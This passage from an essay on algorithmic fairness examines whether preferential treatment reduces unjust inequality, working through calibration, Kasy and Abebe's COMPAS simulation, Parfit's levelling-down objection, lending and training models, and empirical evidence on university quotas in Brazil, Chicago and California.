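Hedden's objection applies only to the altered score. After the change, a score of 70 means a predicted grade of 70 for John and 60 for Carmen, so the scores are no longer calibrated. Using separate cut-offs leaves the scores calibrated. Hedden does say early on that an algorithm's use of different thresholds for different groups "might also constitute unfairness or bias", but this concerns the algorithm's own yes-or-no predictions. Later in the paper, Hedden lists different thresholds among the ways people might respond to injustice without changing a fair algorithm, and cites Aziz Huq's proposal for separate thresholds for Black and white suspects in less serious, non-violent cases.

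Hedden compares the choice to one about congestion charges, which reduce traffic but are hardest on poor drivers. A city could complicate the charge with exemptions, or keep it simple and cut taxes for low earners. In the same way, a score can be designed only to predict, while the university pursues equality through how it uses the prediction.

An accurate score has considerable practical advantages, some of which benefit Carmen. Suppose the university offers extra tutoring to students with predicted grades below 65. Carmen would get it with her accurate score of 60 but not with an altered score of 70. Officials may also try to undo the alteration. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a score miscalibrated by group gives decision-makers who care about the predicted result an incentive to take group membership into account. A scholarship committee that knew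 about the ten points could subtract them, and might subtract too many.

How much such errors matter depends on how the score is used. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes one case in which unequal calibration is unfair and another in which it is not. The cases differ in how the quality of the scores affects the people concerned. If an altered score were used only for admission and everyone involved understood it, it would mislead nobody and would amount to a less convenient way of setting a separate cut-off.

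Separate cut-offs avoid the objection about the meaning of scores, but they do not answer John's complaint about the decision. If relying on a miscalibrated score is wrong because it leads a university to treat people differently by race, then a university with two cut-offs does the same thing deliberately. It still needs a defence such as Dworkin's or Thomson's, but the open method lets others judge whether that defence succeeds. Weerts and colleagues doubt that the engineers who choose a fairness method have the authority to decide what a just distribution is, and ask for openness about the moral reasoning behind such choices. If the university publishes its cut-offs of 70 and 60, John can see how large its preference is and demand a reason for ten points instead of five.

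## Which inequality falls, and at whose expense

Premise 3 of the reconstructed argument says that preferential treatment would reduce an unjust inequality. Judging that claim requires knowing how the reduction comes about and whose outcomes the measure includes. When the university turns John away, Carmen gets the place. But a rule can also narrow the gap between two groups by making one worse off without helping the other, or narrow it while inequality within each group grows.

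### A simulation with COMPAS scores

Kasy and Abebe apply their framework to the Broward County data from the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. They define merit as whether a defendant reoffended within two years, the decision as a score above 4, and the outcome as days in jail. The cut-off follows ProPublica, which counted scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as high, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains.

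Kasy and Abebe use a causal forest to estimate how different scores would change people's time in jail. This method builds many decision trees, each of which groups defendants who are similar in race, sex, age, juvenile record, number of prior offences and degree of the charge. Within each group, it compares the jail time of people with higher and lower scores. It then averages over the trees to estimate the effect of the score for every combination of these features.

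These comparisons show the effect of the score only under the strong assumption that scores are as good as random among people who share all the recorded features. A judge may know that a defendant has a drug problem, for example, and order a longer stay whatever the score. If the drug problem also raised the score, the method would wrongly attribute the extra days to the score. In slides from February 2021, Kasy and Abebe call the assumption "Not credible, but useful for illustration". Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts more generally that the statistical properties of an algorithm reveal much about what happens to people.

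Kasy and Abebe compare the actual scores with two alternatives. In the preferential scenario, every Black defendant's score drops by one point and every white defendant's rises by one. In the perfect-prediction scenario, everyone who went on to reoffend gets a 10 and everyone else gets a 1.

| | Actual scores | Preferential scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with a score above 4 | 59% | 49% | 52% |
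| White defendants with a score above 4 | 35% | 47% | 40% |
| Reoffending among Black defendants above 4 | 64% | 67% | 100% |
| Reoffending among white defendants above 4 | 60% | 55% | 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black defendants | 52.97 | 49.12 | 65.86 |
| Average days in jail, white defendants | 29.47 | 36.90 | 42.85 |
| Between-group gap in days | 23.50 | 12.22 | 23.01 |
| Average days in jail, all defendants | 43.56 | 44.23 | 56.65 |
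| Interquartile range in days | 25.0 | 23.8 | 59.9 |
| Standard deviation of log jail time | 1.89 | 1.81 | 2.10 |

The preferential scores are the least fair of the three by predictive parity, since the difference in reoffending between Black and white high scorers grows from 4 to 12 percentage points. Yet they nearly halve the gap in jail time. Kasy and Abebe want to illustrate this conflict.

The gap narrows by 11.28 days. About a third of that (3.85 days) comes from shorter jail stays for Black defendants, and about two thirds (7.43 days) comes from longer stays for white defendants. The averages imply that 60% of the defendants are Black. For every 1,000 defendants, the preferential scores reduce Black defendants' total time in jail by about 2,300 days and increase white defendants' total by about 3,000 days, so the overall average rises.

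Even if we accept the assumption about random scores, it is uncertain how much of the narrowing comes from longer stays for white defendants and how much from shorter stays for Black defendants. Kasy and Abebe's plot shows estimated effects of roughly 70 to 90 days. If a score above 4 lengthens a defendant's stay by that much, moving a tenth of Black defendants below the threshold should have cut the average stay for Black defendants by 7 to 9 days. The table shows a cut of less than 4 days, and Kasy and Abebe do not explain the difference. With the larger cut, longer stays for white defendants would account for slightly more than half of the narrowing instead of two thirds.

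### The levelling-down objection

If a court applied only the half of the preferential scenario that raises white defendants' scores, the gap would fall from 23.5 to 16.1 days, but no Black defendant would leave jail any sooner. This is levelling down, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made into a well-known objection to egalitarianism.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality for some other moral reason, usually that it results from unjust treatment. A telic egalitarian has to accept that raising white defendants' scores makes things better in one respect, because it reduces inequality. The objection is that this is hard to believe if nobody is better off.

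One reply is that equality is only one value among several. Parfit describes a society in which everyone is at a welfare level of 150. Someone who values both equality and total welfare would prefer a society with half the people at 199 and half at 200, because the gain in welfare is large and the inequality is small. They would still prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200, even though total welfare is slightly higher in the second case. Such an egalitarian can say that the extra days in jail for white defendants make things worse overall.

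Parfit (2012) answers that a moral theory should also be right about which facts count in favour of an outcome. If there is nothing good about the extra days in jail, a theory that implies there is some good in them is mistaken, even if it also implies that the bad outweighs the good. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* is among the works arguing that egalitarians can resist the objection, for instance by denying that an outcome is better in some respect only if it is better for somebody. If a swindler lives happily while his victims are miserable, many people see something bad in his happiness, even if ending it would not help the victims.

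The priority view avoids the difficulty by giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off and no weight to equality itself. On this view, there is no reason to raise white defendants' scores. The full preferential scenario might still be justified, because it benefits some people, but a day in jail would have to count about 1.3 times as much for a Black defendant as for a white one. Someone who looked only at the group averages of 53 and 29 days might accept that weighting. However, the priority view is about individuals. If only crossing the cut-off matters, the rule affects Black defendants who scored 5 and white defendants who scored 4, whose circumstances may be much alike.

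Deontic egalitarians can appeal to Parfit's distinction between comparative justice, which depends on how others are treated, and non-comparative justice, which depends only on what each person is due. Parfit notes that a court that treats everyone equally unjustly commits no comparative injustice. Longer stays for white defendants could therefore remove a comparative injustice to Black defendants. But if those stays are longer than the white defendants deserve, they are unjust in the non-comparative sense, and the Black defendants' stays remain as unjust in that sense as before.

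Kasy and Abebe's welfare weights show in advance which measures reward levelling down. If the measure is the average of Y^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, a small gain to a person has a weight proportional to Y^(γ − 1). This is positive for everyone, so making someone poorer never improves the measure. For the between-group gap, the weights are

1/P for a member of the disadvantaged group, and

−1/(1 − P) for a member of the advantaged group,

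where P is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. The minus sign means that the measure improves whenever an advantaged person loses. In the Broward data P is 0.6, because more of the defendants are Black. Releasing one Black defendant a day earlier therefore counts for 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while keeping one white defendant in jail a day longer counts for 1/0.4, or 2.5. An official who cared only about the gap would get more from the second measure than from the first. The variance has a similar flaw, since it can fall when someone above the average loses.

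### Lowering scores without raising any

A court could instead lower Black defendants' scores by a point and leave white defendants' scores alone, which is closer to what Zhang proposes. In the simulation, Black defendants would then spend an average of 49.12 days in jail and white defendants 29.47, a gap of 19.65 days. The average for all defendants would fall to about 41 days. Nobody would spend longer in jail, but the gap would narrow by only a sixth instead of almost a half. Narrowing it to 12 days this way would mean lowering Black defendants' scores by about three points, if each point had the same effect as the first.

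The one-sided rule puts potential victims of crime at greater risk, which the measures above leave out. The table's rounded percentages imply that about half of the Black defendants who scored 5, whom the rule would move below the cut-off, reoffended within two years. If their risk was constant over that time, about one of them reoffended for every 1,050 days they spent at liberty. The 2,300 days of jail that the rule spares per 1,000 defendants would then lead to about two more cases of reoffending. This rough estimate assumes that jail prevents crime only while it lasts. If detention also makes people more likely to offend later, as some research Zhang cites suggests, the increase would be smaller. Cuts of two or three points would lead to more reoffending per day spared, because they would reach defendants with higher risks.

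By the same method, about 40% of the white defendants who scored 4 reoffended, and the 3,000 extra days that the preferential scenario imposes on white defendants would prevent about two cases. The two-sided rule would then leave crime roughly unchanged, and it would not strictly be levelling down, because some potential victims would gain. But that benefit does not support an egalitarian defence of the rule, because if preventing crime justifies jailing white defendants at a given risk, it also justifies jailing Black defendants at the same risk.

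A court might also keep the risk scores and change how it responds to them. Mayson argues for a supportive response to risk, which could narrow the gap in jail time without jailing anyone for longer. Support costs money, though, and some defendants might be too dangerous to release even with it.

The designers of fair algorithms face the same choice, because most of their criteria require only that some quantity be equal across groups. According to Kasy and Abebe, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen have shown that stricter fairness criteria can lead to worse outcomes for advantaged and disadvantaged groups alike. One alternative to making an algorithm serve one group worse is to collect better data on the group it already serves badly. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) argues that this may not be enough, since social inequalities persist even in better data.

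Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticise this tendency in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), whose subtitle refers to "strict egalitarianism by default". Their alternative is "leveling up". If low selection rates or low accuracy harm people, designers should set a minimum that every group must reach, instead of requiring the groups to be equal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi discuss this proposal at length in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024).

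For COMPAS, a levelling-up rule might require that, in every group, at most 25% of the defendants who are not arrested again have a medium or high score. A court in Broward County would then have to lower the figure for Black defendants from 45%, and it could not meet the requirement by treating white defendants worse. But with the same information about defendants, it could lower that figure only by also giving low scores to more people who will reoffend.

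A minimum also allows large differences above it. Hertweck and colleagues point out that it suits people who think it is enough for, say, 80% of every group to have what they need, even if one group does much better. Anyone who thinks the remaining difference is unjust still needs a criterion of equality. The distinction matters for premise 3 because only gaps that leave a group below the minimum are unjust under the first standard, whereas all gaps are unjust under an egalitarian one.

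### Parity between groups and inequality within them

Levelling down can also increase inequality among individuals. Kasy and Abebe show this with an example in which a reform imposes predictive parity on an employer. Half of the applicants are in group 1, split equally among merits of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The other half are in group 0, split equally between merits of 1 and 2. Average merit is 1.5 in both groups, but merit varies more in group 1. The wage is 0.7, and each person's outcome is their merit, plus 1 if they get a job.

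Without a predictive parity requirement, the employer hires everyone whose merit is at least 1. Its hires have an average merit of 2 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 0, which violates predictive parity. To comply, the employer stops hiring members of group 0 with a merit of 1, which raises that group's average to 2. Those people lose their jobs and nobody gains one. The variance of outcomes rises from 1.23 (Kasy and Abebe print 1.24) to 1.61, and average welfare, measured by the square root of each outcome, falls from 1.43 to 1.33.

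The reform reverses the gap between the groups' average outcomes without narrowing it. Group 0's average falls from 2.5 to 2 while group 1's stays at 2.25, so group 0's lead of 0.25 becomes a lead of 0.25 for group 1. The whole increase in variance comes from within group 0, whose members had outcomes of 2 or 3 before the reform and have outcomes of 1 or 3 after it.

Kasy and Abebe do not consider hiring everybody, which would also satisfy predictive parity because the average merit of the hires would then be 1.5 in each group.

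| Rule | Variance of outcomes | Between-group gap | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone with merit of at least 1 | 1.23 | 0.25, group 0 ahead | 0.8875 |
| Comply by rejecting members of group 0 | 1.61 | 0.25, group 1 ahead | 0.8125 |
| Comply by hiring everyone | 0.75 | 0 | 0.8000 |

Hiring everyone eliminates the gap and gives the most equal distribution of the three. It costs the employer only slightly more than rejecting people from group 0, but an employer that wants to comply as cheaply as possible will reject them. The example therefore shows that a parity requirement lets the employer choose between levelling up and levelling down, and that the employer may have a reason to level down. It does not show that predictive parity must increase inequality. A regulator could prevent levelling down by also forbidding the employer to hire fewer people.

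*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an index by Speicher that divides overall unfairness into a between-group and a within-group part. Reducing one part can increase the other, and the user of the algorithm may have to decide which matters more. The variance divides in the same way. In the employer's case, its between-group part stays at about 0.02 after the reform, while its within-group part rises from 1.22 to 1.59.

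Perfect prediction has a similar effect in the COMPAS simulation. The gap between Black and white defendants hardly changes, falling from 23.5 to 23.0 days. But the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of all defendants, widens from 25.0 to 59.9 days, because everyone who will reoffend gets the highest possible score and everyone else gets the lowest. An auditor who checked only the racial gap would see almost no change. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality both between and within racial groups increases from the preferential scenario to the actual scores and again to perfect prediction. But the gap falls slightly at the last step, and their figures for spread cover all defendants together, so they don't measure inequality within each race.

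If jail should be for people who would otherwise reoffend, justice requires the wider spread. But someone who thinks reoffending largely results from social disadvantage will see the wider spread as further harm to people who were already badly off. The scenario also raises the average stay by 13 days, although slightly fewer defendants score above 4. This suggests that the estimates depend on how high a score is as well as on whether it passes the cut-off, and that part of the wider spread comes from the extreme scores of 1 and 10.

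### The best-off members of a disadvantaged group

Critics of affirmative action have long objected that it helps the members of a disadvantaged group who need it least. A lower cut-off benefits only applicants who just miss the higher one. Suppose a quarter of a university's 400 minority applicants come from well-off families, and 40% of these well-off applicants have predicted grades between the two cut-offs, compared with 10% of the other minority applicants. The lower cut-off then helps 40 applicants from well-off families and 30 from the rest, so more than half of the beneficiaries are well-off.

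A preferential rule can make individuals less equal while making groups more equal. Suppose that a place adds $15,000 a year to anyone's income. Under a single cut-off, it goes to a white applicant who would otherwise earn $25,000 and who now earns $40,000, the same as a minority applicant who was turned down. If the preferential rule gives the place to the minority applicant instead, that applicant earns $55,000 and the white applicant earns $25,000. The gap between the groups' averages shrinks if the white average was higher, but the two applicants' incomes are $30,000 apart instead of equal.

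The COMPAS simulation has the same feature. Lowering Black defendants' scores by one point moves those who scored exactly 5, a tenth of the group, below the cut-off. The 49% who scored 6 or more stay above it, and they presumably include most of those who spend longest in jail.

Kasy writes that if the members of a group are worse off on average, improving their welfare should be a priority. The objection is that this does not follow for every member. A measure that gives more weight to poorer individuals would favour the poorer applicant in the example, who is white. Hertweck and colleagues identify a related problem with rules that aim to help the group with the lowest average. If the very worst-off people belong to a group that also has many well-off members, such a rule gives them no priority.

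Defenders of group preferences can respond by making the rule more precise. A university could lower the cut-off only for minority applicants from poor families, or for poor applicants of every race. The number of minority students admitted would then depend on who applies and with what grades, so estimating it requires admissions data. Whether family income is an adequate measure of disadvantage also depends on how far money protects people from racial disadvantage. If employers and police officers treat a surgeon's son as they treat other young Black men, his parents' income doesn't fully reflect how well off he is.

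The strength of the objection also depends on the purpose of the rule. It is serious if the aim is to help the worst-off individuals. Someone who, like Eidelson, wants to weaken the link between race and position can accept that many beneficiaries are middle class, since they too may help to weaken it by becoming judges or managers. But this defence makes it harder to say that justice requires the rule because of what its beneficiaries are owed. Kasy's framework allows a compromise, because its measure of social welfare can include the principle that race should not determine how well people's lives go. The measure would then count both individual and racial inequality, and somebody would have to decide how much each matters.

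### What a gap between groups can reveal

Hertweck and colleagues give an example in which individual inequality is not all that matters. Six equally talented and motivated people earn hourly wages of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros, and three of them belong to a marginalised group. In one version these three earn 20, 40 and 60 euros, and in the other they earn 10, 20 and 30. The six wages are the same in both versions, so every measure that ignores who earns what gives the same result. Hertweck and colleagues argue that someone who cares about structural injustice should nevertheless prefer the first version.

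Hertweck and colleagues explain the difference by separating two questions that researchers on algorithmic fairness often treat as one. A theory of distributive justice describes how benefits and harms should be spread over individuals. No real system matches such an ideal, so some people get more or less than they should. Group measures test whether those departures from the ideal fall systematically on some groups, a pattern they call structural injustice. On this view, equality between groups is not itself the ideal distribution.

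A distribution can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to each member of a small group and a B to everyone else. Because the group is small, grades vary little across the class, but comparing the group averages reveals the bias. If a bank clerk decides each loan application by tossing a coin, equally deserving applicants get very different results. This is unjust to individuals, but the injustice does not follow group lines.

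This is a good answer to the charge that group comparisons have no place in a theory about individuals. It also means that nobody can judge the gap in jail time without first specifying how much time each defendant should spend in jail. Suppose the ideal is that people go to jail if and only if they would otherwise reoffend. Perfect prediction then comes close to the ideal, and the remaining gap of 23 days is no sign of structural injustice. On this theory, the right comparison is between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend. If the ideal instead allows for the unjust conditions that lead people to offend, much of the 23-day gap may be a departure from it that falls mainly on Black defendants. The group measure cannot settle which ideal is correct, so premise 2, that the existing inequality is unjust, needs a separate argument.

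A test that detects an injustice does not determine the remedy. The biased teacher harmed every member of the group equally, so raising each of their grades from C to B corrects the injustice. Suppose instead that the teacher gave half of the group a D and the other half a B, when they all deserved a B. Their average is still a C, and raising all their grades by one step would bring the average to a B, level with the rest of the class. But the students would now have a C or an A instead of the B they deserved. A uniform preference for a group corrects an injustice only to the extent that the injustice harmed all its members similarly.

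## Whether preferential decisions reduce inequality in practice

Premise 3, that preferential treatment would reduce an unjust inequality, was guaranteed to be true in the hiring examples because a job always added the same amount to a person's income. In practice, a favourable decision can harm the person who gets it, change how hard people prepare, or lose value once others know about the lower cut-off. The evidence on whether these effects occur differs considerably between lending, university admissions and hiring.

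### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that lends to people whose credit scores exceed a cut-off. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the borrower's score on average by

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150,

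which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. The bank has a break-even point of its own. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers whose ρ is above 80%. It therefore turns down people with a chance between 67% and 80%, although a loan would help them on average.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 members, and the bank lends to them in order, from the safest to the riskiest. The table shows profit as a multiple of what the bank earns on one repaid loan.

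| Who gets a loan | Average change in score across the group | Bank's profit on the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people with a 90% chance of repaying | +10.5 | +10 |
| Also 20 people with a 75% chance | +14.25 | +5 |
| Also 30 people with a 60% chance | +9.75 | −25 |
| Also 30 people with a 40% chance | −8.25 | −85 |

The first row shows the result when the bank maximises profit. The second row shows the result with a modestly lower cut-off, which is best for the disadvantaged group. If the other group's lending rate were 70% and the bank had to match it, the disadvantaged group would do slightly worse than with no preference. Lending to everyone in the disadvantaged group would lower that group's average score.

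Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates for Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower the average. A rule that equalised lending rates only among people who would repay never lowered it. A drop is also less likely if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

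Later work extends the model to a second round, in which the same bank meets the same people with their new scores. Take an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, on whom the bank expects to break even. If she repays, her chance might rise to 85%, and her next loan would earn the bank 0.25 on average. If she defaults, the bank turns her down next time and loses nothing more. Lending to her now is therefore worth an extra 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the bank can profitably lend to some people slightly below the old cut-off. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, prove a general version of this. If repayment improves people's prospects, and the fairness rule never lowers any group's acceptance rate, then a bank that gives fairness little or no weight could have chosen a fairer policy that was at least as good for both sides and better for one. They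 also warn that a lender aiming for accurate predictions instead of profit can gain when borrowers default, because people with ruined scores are easy to classify.

These results come from mathematical proofs and simulations, not from observing borrowers under a real preferential rule. Liu and colleagues chose the 75- and 150-point figures and assumed that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes such part-real, part-invented data as common in the field, and its own lending model moves a borrower up or down one step on a ten-step scale. In another simulation, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), the disadvantaged group's scores barely improved over several rounds of lending, with or without a fairness rule. The models establish that a lower cut-off can backfire, and roughly where, but a regulator can't use them to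 determine whether a particular bank is near that point.

### Preferences and the incentive to train

A lower cut-off may also affect people before anyone decides about them. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, 1993) analyses this with a model in which workers decide whether to train for a demanding job, and employers see only the result of an imperfect test of whether they trained.

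In an example of this mechanism, a job pays a $10,000 bonus. Trained workers score high 60% of the time and middling 40% of the time, while untrained workers score middling 20% of the time and low 80%. In both groups, training costs $1,000 for a fifth of people, $7,000 for half and $12,000 for the rest. An employer appoints anyone who is more likely than not to be trained.

| Whom the employer appoints | Chance if trained | Chance if untrained | What training is worth |
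|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers only | 60% | 0% | $6,000 |
| High and middling scorers | 100% | 20% | $8,000 |
| Also five in eight of the low scorers | 100% | 70% | $3,000 |

If employers think that 70% of a group have trained, they appoint its middling scorers as well as its high scorers, because 82% of the middling scorers would then be trained. Training is then worth $8,000, so 70% of the group train and the employers are right. If employers think that only 20% of a group have trained, they appoint only its high scorers, because just a third of the middling scorers would be trained. Training is then worth $6,000, so 20% of the group train and the employers are right again. Two groups with identical abilities can therefore end up with appointment rates of 76% and 12%, even though employers' beliefs about both are correct.

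Suppose a regulator now requires equal appointment rates. In the better outcome, employers start to trust the disadvantaged group's middling scorers. Training becomes worth $8,000, 70% of the group train, and employers would then treat both groups alike even without the rule. But employers may continue to believe that only 20% of the group have trained. If the group is small, the employers' cheapest way to comply is to appoint all its high and middling scorers and most of its low scorers. Training is then worth only $3,000, because untrained people will probably get the job anyway. So only 20% train, which confirms the employers' belief. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The gap in appointments has closed, but it would reopen as soon as the regulator withdrew the rule.

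We can't tell from theory alone which case to expect. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) summarises a model by Hu and Chen that has a good outcome. The model imposes equal hiring rates only in a temporary labour market, and workers carry the reputations they build there into a permanent one that has no such rule.

The best evidence on preparation comes from Brazil, where a 2012 law reserves half the places at federal universities for students from public high schools. Mello, Melo and Santos (2026), in *Shifting Pathways*, compared areas where the law greatly increased the number of reserved places with areas where it changed less. In the areas with large increases, 1.5 percentage points more public-school students finished high school on time, from a base of 55%, and 2.2 points more took the university entrance exam, from a base of 43%. Private-school students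 finished school at the same rate as before, but 2 points fewer took the exam. Estevan, Gall and Morin (2015), in *How does affirmative action without quota work?* (a later version is titled *Redistribution without Distortion*), studied the University of Campinas, which gave bonus points instead of reserving places. They found a sizeable shift in who got in and surprisingly little change in behaviour.

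These results are evidence against the trap, at least for university entrance, but they don't rule it out for jobs. Students who finish school haven't necessarily learned more there, and those who still need a competitive score to get a university place have plenty of reason to study. Coate and Loury's bad case requires a cut-off so low that most unprepared people pass. Mello and colleagues also report that some studies of other preferential schemes have found positive effects on preparation, some have found negative effects, and others have found none.

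### Stigma and mismatch

The preferential employer in the earlier example hired 300 disadvantaged applicants, 200 of them productive, and 100 advantaged applicants, all productive. Another firm that knew only that someone had worked there and which group they belonged to would estimate a 67% chance that a disadvantaged worker was productive and a 100% chance for an advantaged one. The rule that helped the 100 unproductive workers would therefore hurt the job prospects of the 200 productive workers in the same group. This is the rational form of the stigma objection, but stigma can also take a less rational form. In experiments that Madeline Heilman and colleagues published in 1992, people rated a newly hired woman as less competent if they had learned that affirmative action played a part in her hiring.

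Such experiments measure opinions about strangers described on paper. The earnings of people who received preferences are a better test of whether stigma cancels out the gain, which is what matters for premise 3. Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2023) studied Rio de Janeiro State University, an elite institution that reserved 45% of its places for Black and low-income students. Students who only just got in through the reserved tracks earned 14% more early in their careers as a result. Employers may have discounted their degrees, but not by enough to cancel out the benefit.

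Preferences may also harm the students they admit through what is called mismatch. In 2004 the law professor Richard Sander argued that they place Black students in American law schools where they cannot keep up, so that these students learn less and fail more often than they would have elsewhere. Studies of this hypothesis have reached different results depending on whom they compare the students with. *Affirmative Action in Centralized College Admissions Systems* (Barahona, Dobbin and Otero, 2023) lists recent studies from California, India and Brazil that use something close to a natural experiment, and none of them finds mismatch. The paper's own estimates also suggest no mismatch. If weaker students gained little from demanding courses, entrance scores should matter more for later earnings on selective courses than on others, but the paper finds that they do not.

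The beneficiaries of preferential decisions may struggle at first. *Bridging the Gap* (Oliveira, Santos and Severnini, 2023) describes mismatch followed by catching up under a Brazilian quota. A study that measured only first-year grades would therefore exaggerate the problem.

### Brazil's university quotas

Brazil offers unusually clear evidence because a central system assigns most federal university places by exam score, with separate cut-offs for reserved and open places, so researchers can identify who got in because of the rule. The preferences are also large. In simulations by Barahona and colleagues, cut-offs for reserved places average 35 points lower than for open places, or about half a standard deviation.

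Barahona and colleagues compared students just above and just below each cut-off. Public-school students who narrowly won a reserved place were more likely to be at university four years later, and on better courses. Private-school students who narrowly missed an open place had small estimated losses that were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of them went to good private universities that poorer students could not afford.

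A quota affects many more people than those near a cut-off, since a student who loses a place at one university may take somebody else's at the next. To trace these effects, Barahona and colleagues built a model of 327,633 applicants in the state of Minas Gerais. They used random variation in exam scores, which affected where applicants could get in. Markers differ in strictness, each candidate's essay goes to two of them at random, and the order of questions makes some test booklets harder than others. In the model, the 50% quota moves 10,080 public-school students and 14,300 private-school students to a different course or out of the federal system. Among those who move, the average gain is 67% larger than the average loss.

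The quota raises projected lifetime earnings by an average of 1.02% for public-school students and lowers them by 1.34% for private-school students. These averages include the many students whom the quota doesn't affect. Across both groups, average earnings fall by 0.014%. The quota therefore shifts earnings from the better-off group to the worse-off one, but closes only a small part of the gap between them. If public-school students would otherwise have earned 60% of what private-school students earn, the quota raises that to about 61.4%.

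These are projections, because the students were too young to have careers. The study estimated their earnings from their courses and progress, using earlier graduates as a guide. The method assumes that the quota did not change how much employers value a degree or how much students learn from one another.

Mello and colleagues followed whole cohorts from the start of high school and found that larger quotas narrowed the gap in access to the most selective courses. Public-school students' enrolment on these courses rose by 2.1 percentage points, while private-school students' fell by 2. Private-school students' enrolment at federal universities also fell, by 1.3 points, but their enrolment at private universities rose by 2, and the proportion who completed a degree within the period studied rose by 1 point, from a base of 25%. The study found no such rise for public-school students.

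Mello and colleagues then weighted each change by the earnings usually associated with it. If someone who has only finished high school earns $10,000 a year, the larger quotas were worth about $69 a year to the average public-school student and $106 to the average private-school student. On that measure, the gap between the two groups grew slightly.

The index behind this finding understates what the quota did for public-school students in two ways. It treats all federal degrees as worth the same, so it leaves out the move to more selective courses, where public-school students gained most. It also stops about six years after high school, when 23% of those who will graduate from federal universities are still studying, compared with 12% at private ones. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer a narrower income gap from a narrower admissions gap.

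The students who lost federal places did so well because private universities in Brazil fill only about half their seats and could admit these students without turning others away. The result would be different in a country whose good universities are all full.

*The Direct and Spillover Effects of Large-scale Affirmative Action* (2023) used records of actual earnings to study Rio de Janeiro State University. Alongside the 14% gain for those who just got in, it reports a large fall in earnings among the most highly ranked students, who would have got in under any rule. They learned less, and their university contacts became less valuable. Some of the narrowing of the gap between groups was therefore levelling down. By contrast, *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (2023), a survey of the Brazilian research, found no evidence of harm to beneficiaries'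 classmates. The two findings may be compatible, because the Rio scheme was large and an elite university offers connections as well as teaching, so changing its intake could do more harm.

The survey also found that quotas based on race raised the share of Black students at federal universities, whereas quotas based only on income did not. The central admissions system seems to have disadvantaged poorer students until the quotas offset this effect. Mello (2022), in *Centralized Admissions, Affirmative Action, and Access of Low-Income Students to Higher Education*, found that letting everyone apply through one national platform drew richer students to the least competitive courses, where they crowded out poorer ones.

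### Chicago, California and admissions since 2023

Chicago's selective public high schools fill about 30% of their places by score alone. They divide the rest equally among four tiers of neighbourhoods, ranked by social and economic conditions, and admit the highest scorers from each tier. Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak (2021) studied how much this scheme lowers the entrance scores of admitted students. The two most sought-after schools could have avoided about three quarters of the fall in scores by considering race directly to reach the same racial mix. The scheme also admitted fewer low-income students than racial quotas would have.

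The results for the favoured students are less encouraging. Lisa Barrow, Lauren Sartain and Marisa de la Torre (2020) compared applicants just above and below the cut-offs and found that the selective schools did not raise test scores. Students from poor neighbourhoods who got in received lower grades than similar students who missed out, and were less likely to go on to a selective college, probably because they ranked lower among stronger classmates. This is a form of mismatch that arises because colleges consider grades in admissions. The study did not track students' incomes. If the schools add so little, the students who lost places to the scheme may not have lost much either.

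California's voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996, and the ban affected admissions from 1998. Zachary Bleemer (2022) compared Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants to the University of California with other applicants, before and after the ban. After it, the minority applicants enrolled at less selective universities, and fewer of them completed degrees. Between the ages of 24 and 34 they earned about 5% less a year than they would have without the ban, with the fall concentrated among Hispanic applicants. These results contradict the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that preferences harm students by placing them at universities too selective for them.

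The 5% is measured relative to the other applicants, so it shows how the gap between the two groups changed, not how much each group gained or lost. It supports premise 3 fairly directly because it is based on actual earnings over a decade. On the effects on displaced students, Barahona and colleagues cite work by Bleemer and a study by Sandra Black and colleagues of Texas, which guarantees places at its public universities to the top students of every high school. In both, students who gained access went on to earn more, and those who narrowly lost it did not earn less. None of these studies reports the effect on income inequality across the whole population.

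Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, the Black share of new students has changed by different amounts at different American universities. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology it fell from 13% to 5% in the first year. At Harvard it fell from 18% to 14%, and then to 11.5% in 2025. At Yale it hardly changed in the first year. The first students admitted under the new rules will not normally graduate until 2028, so these figures cover admissions but not yet any effect on income.

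### Exploring unfamiliar applicants

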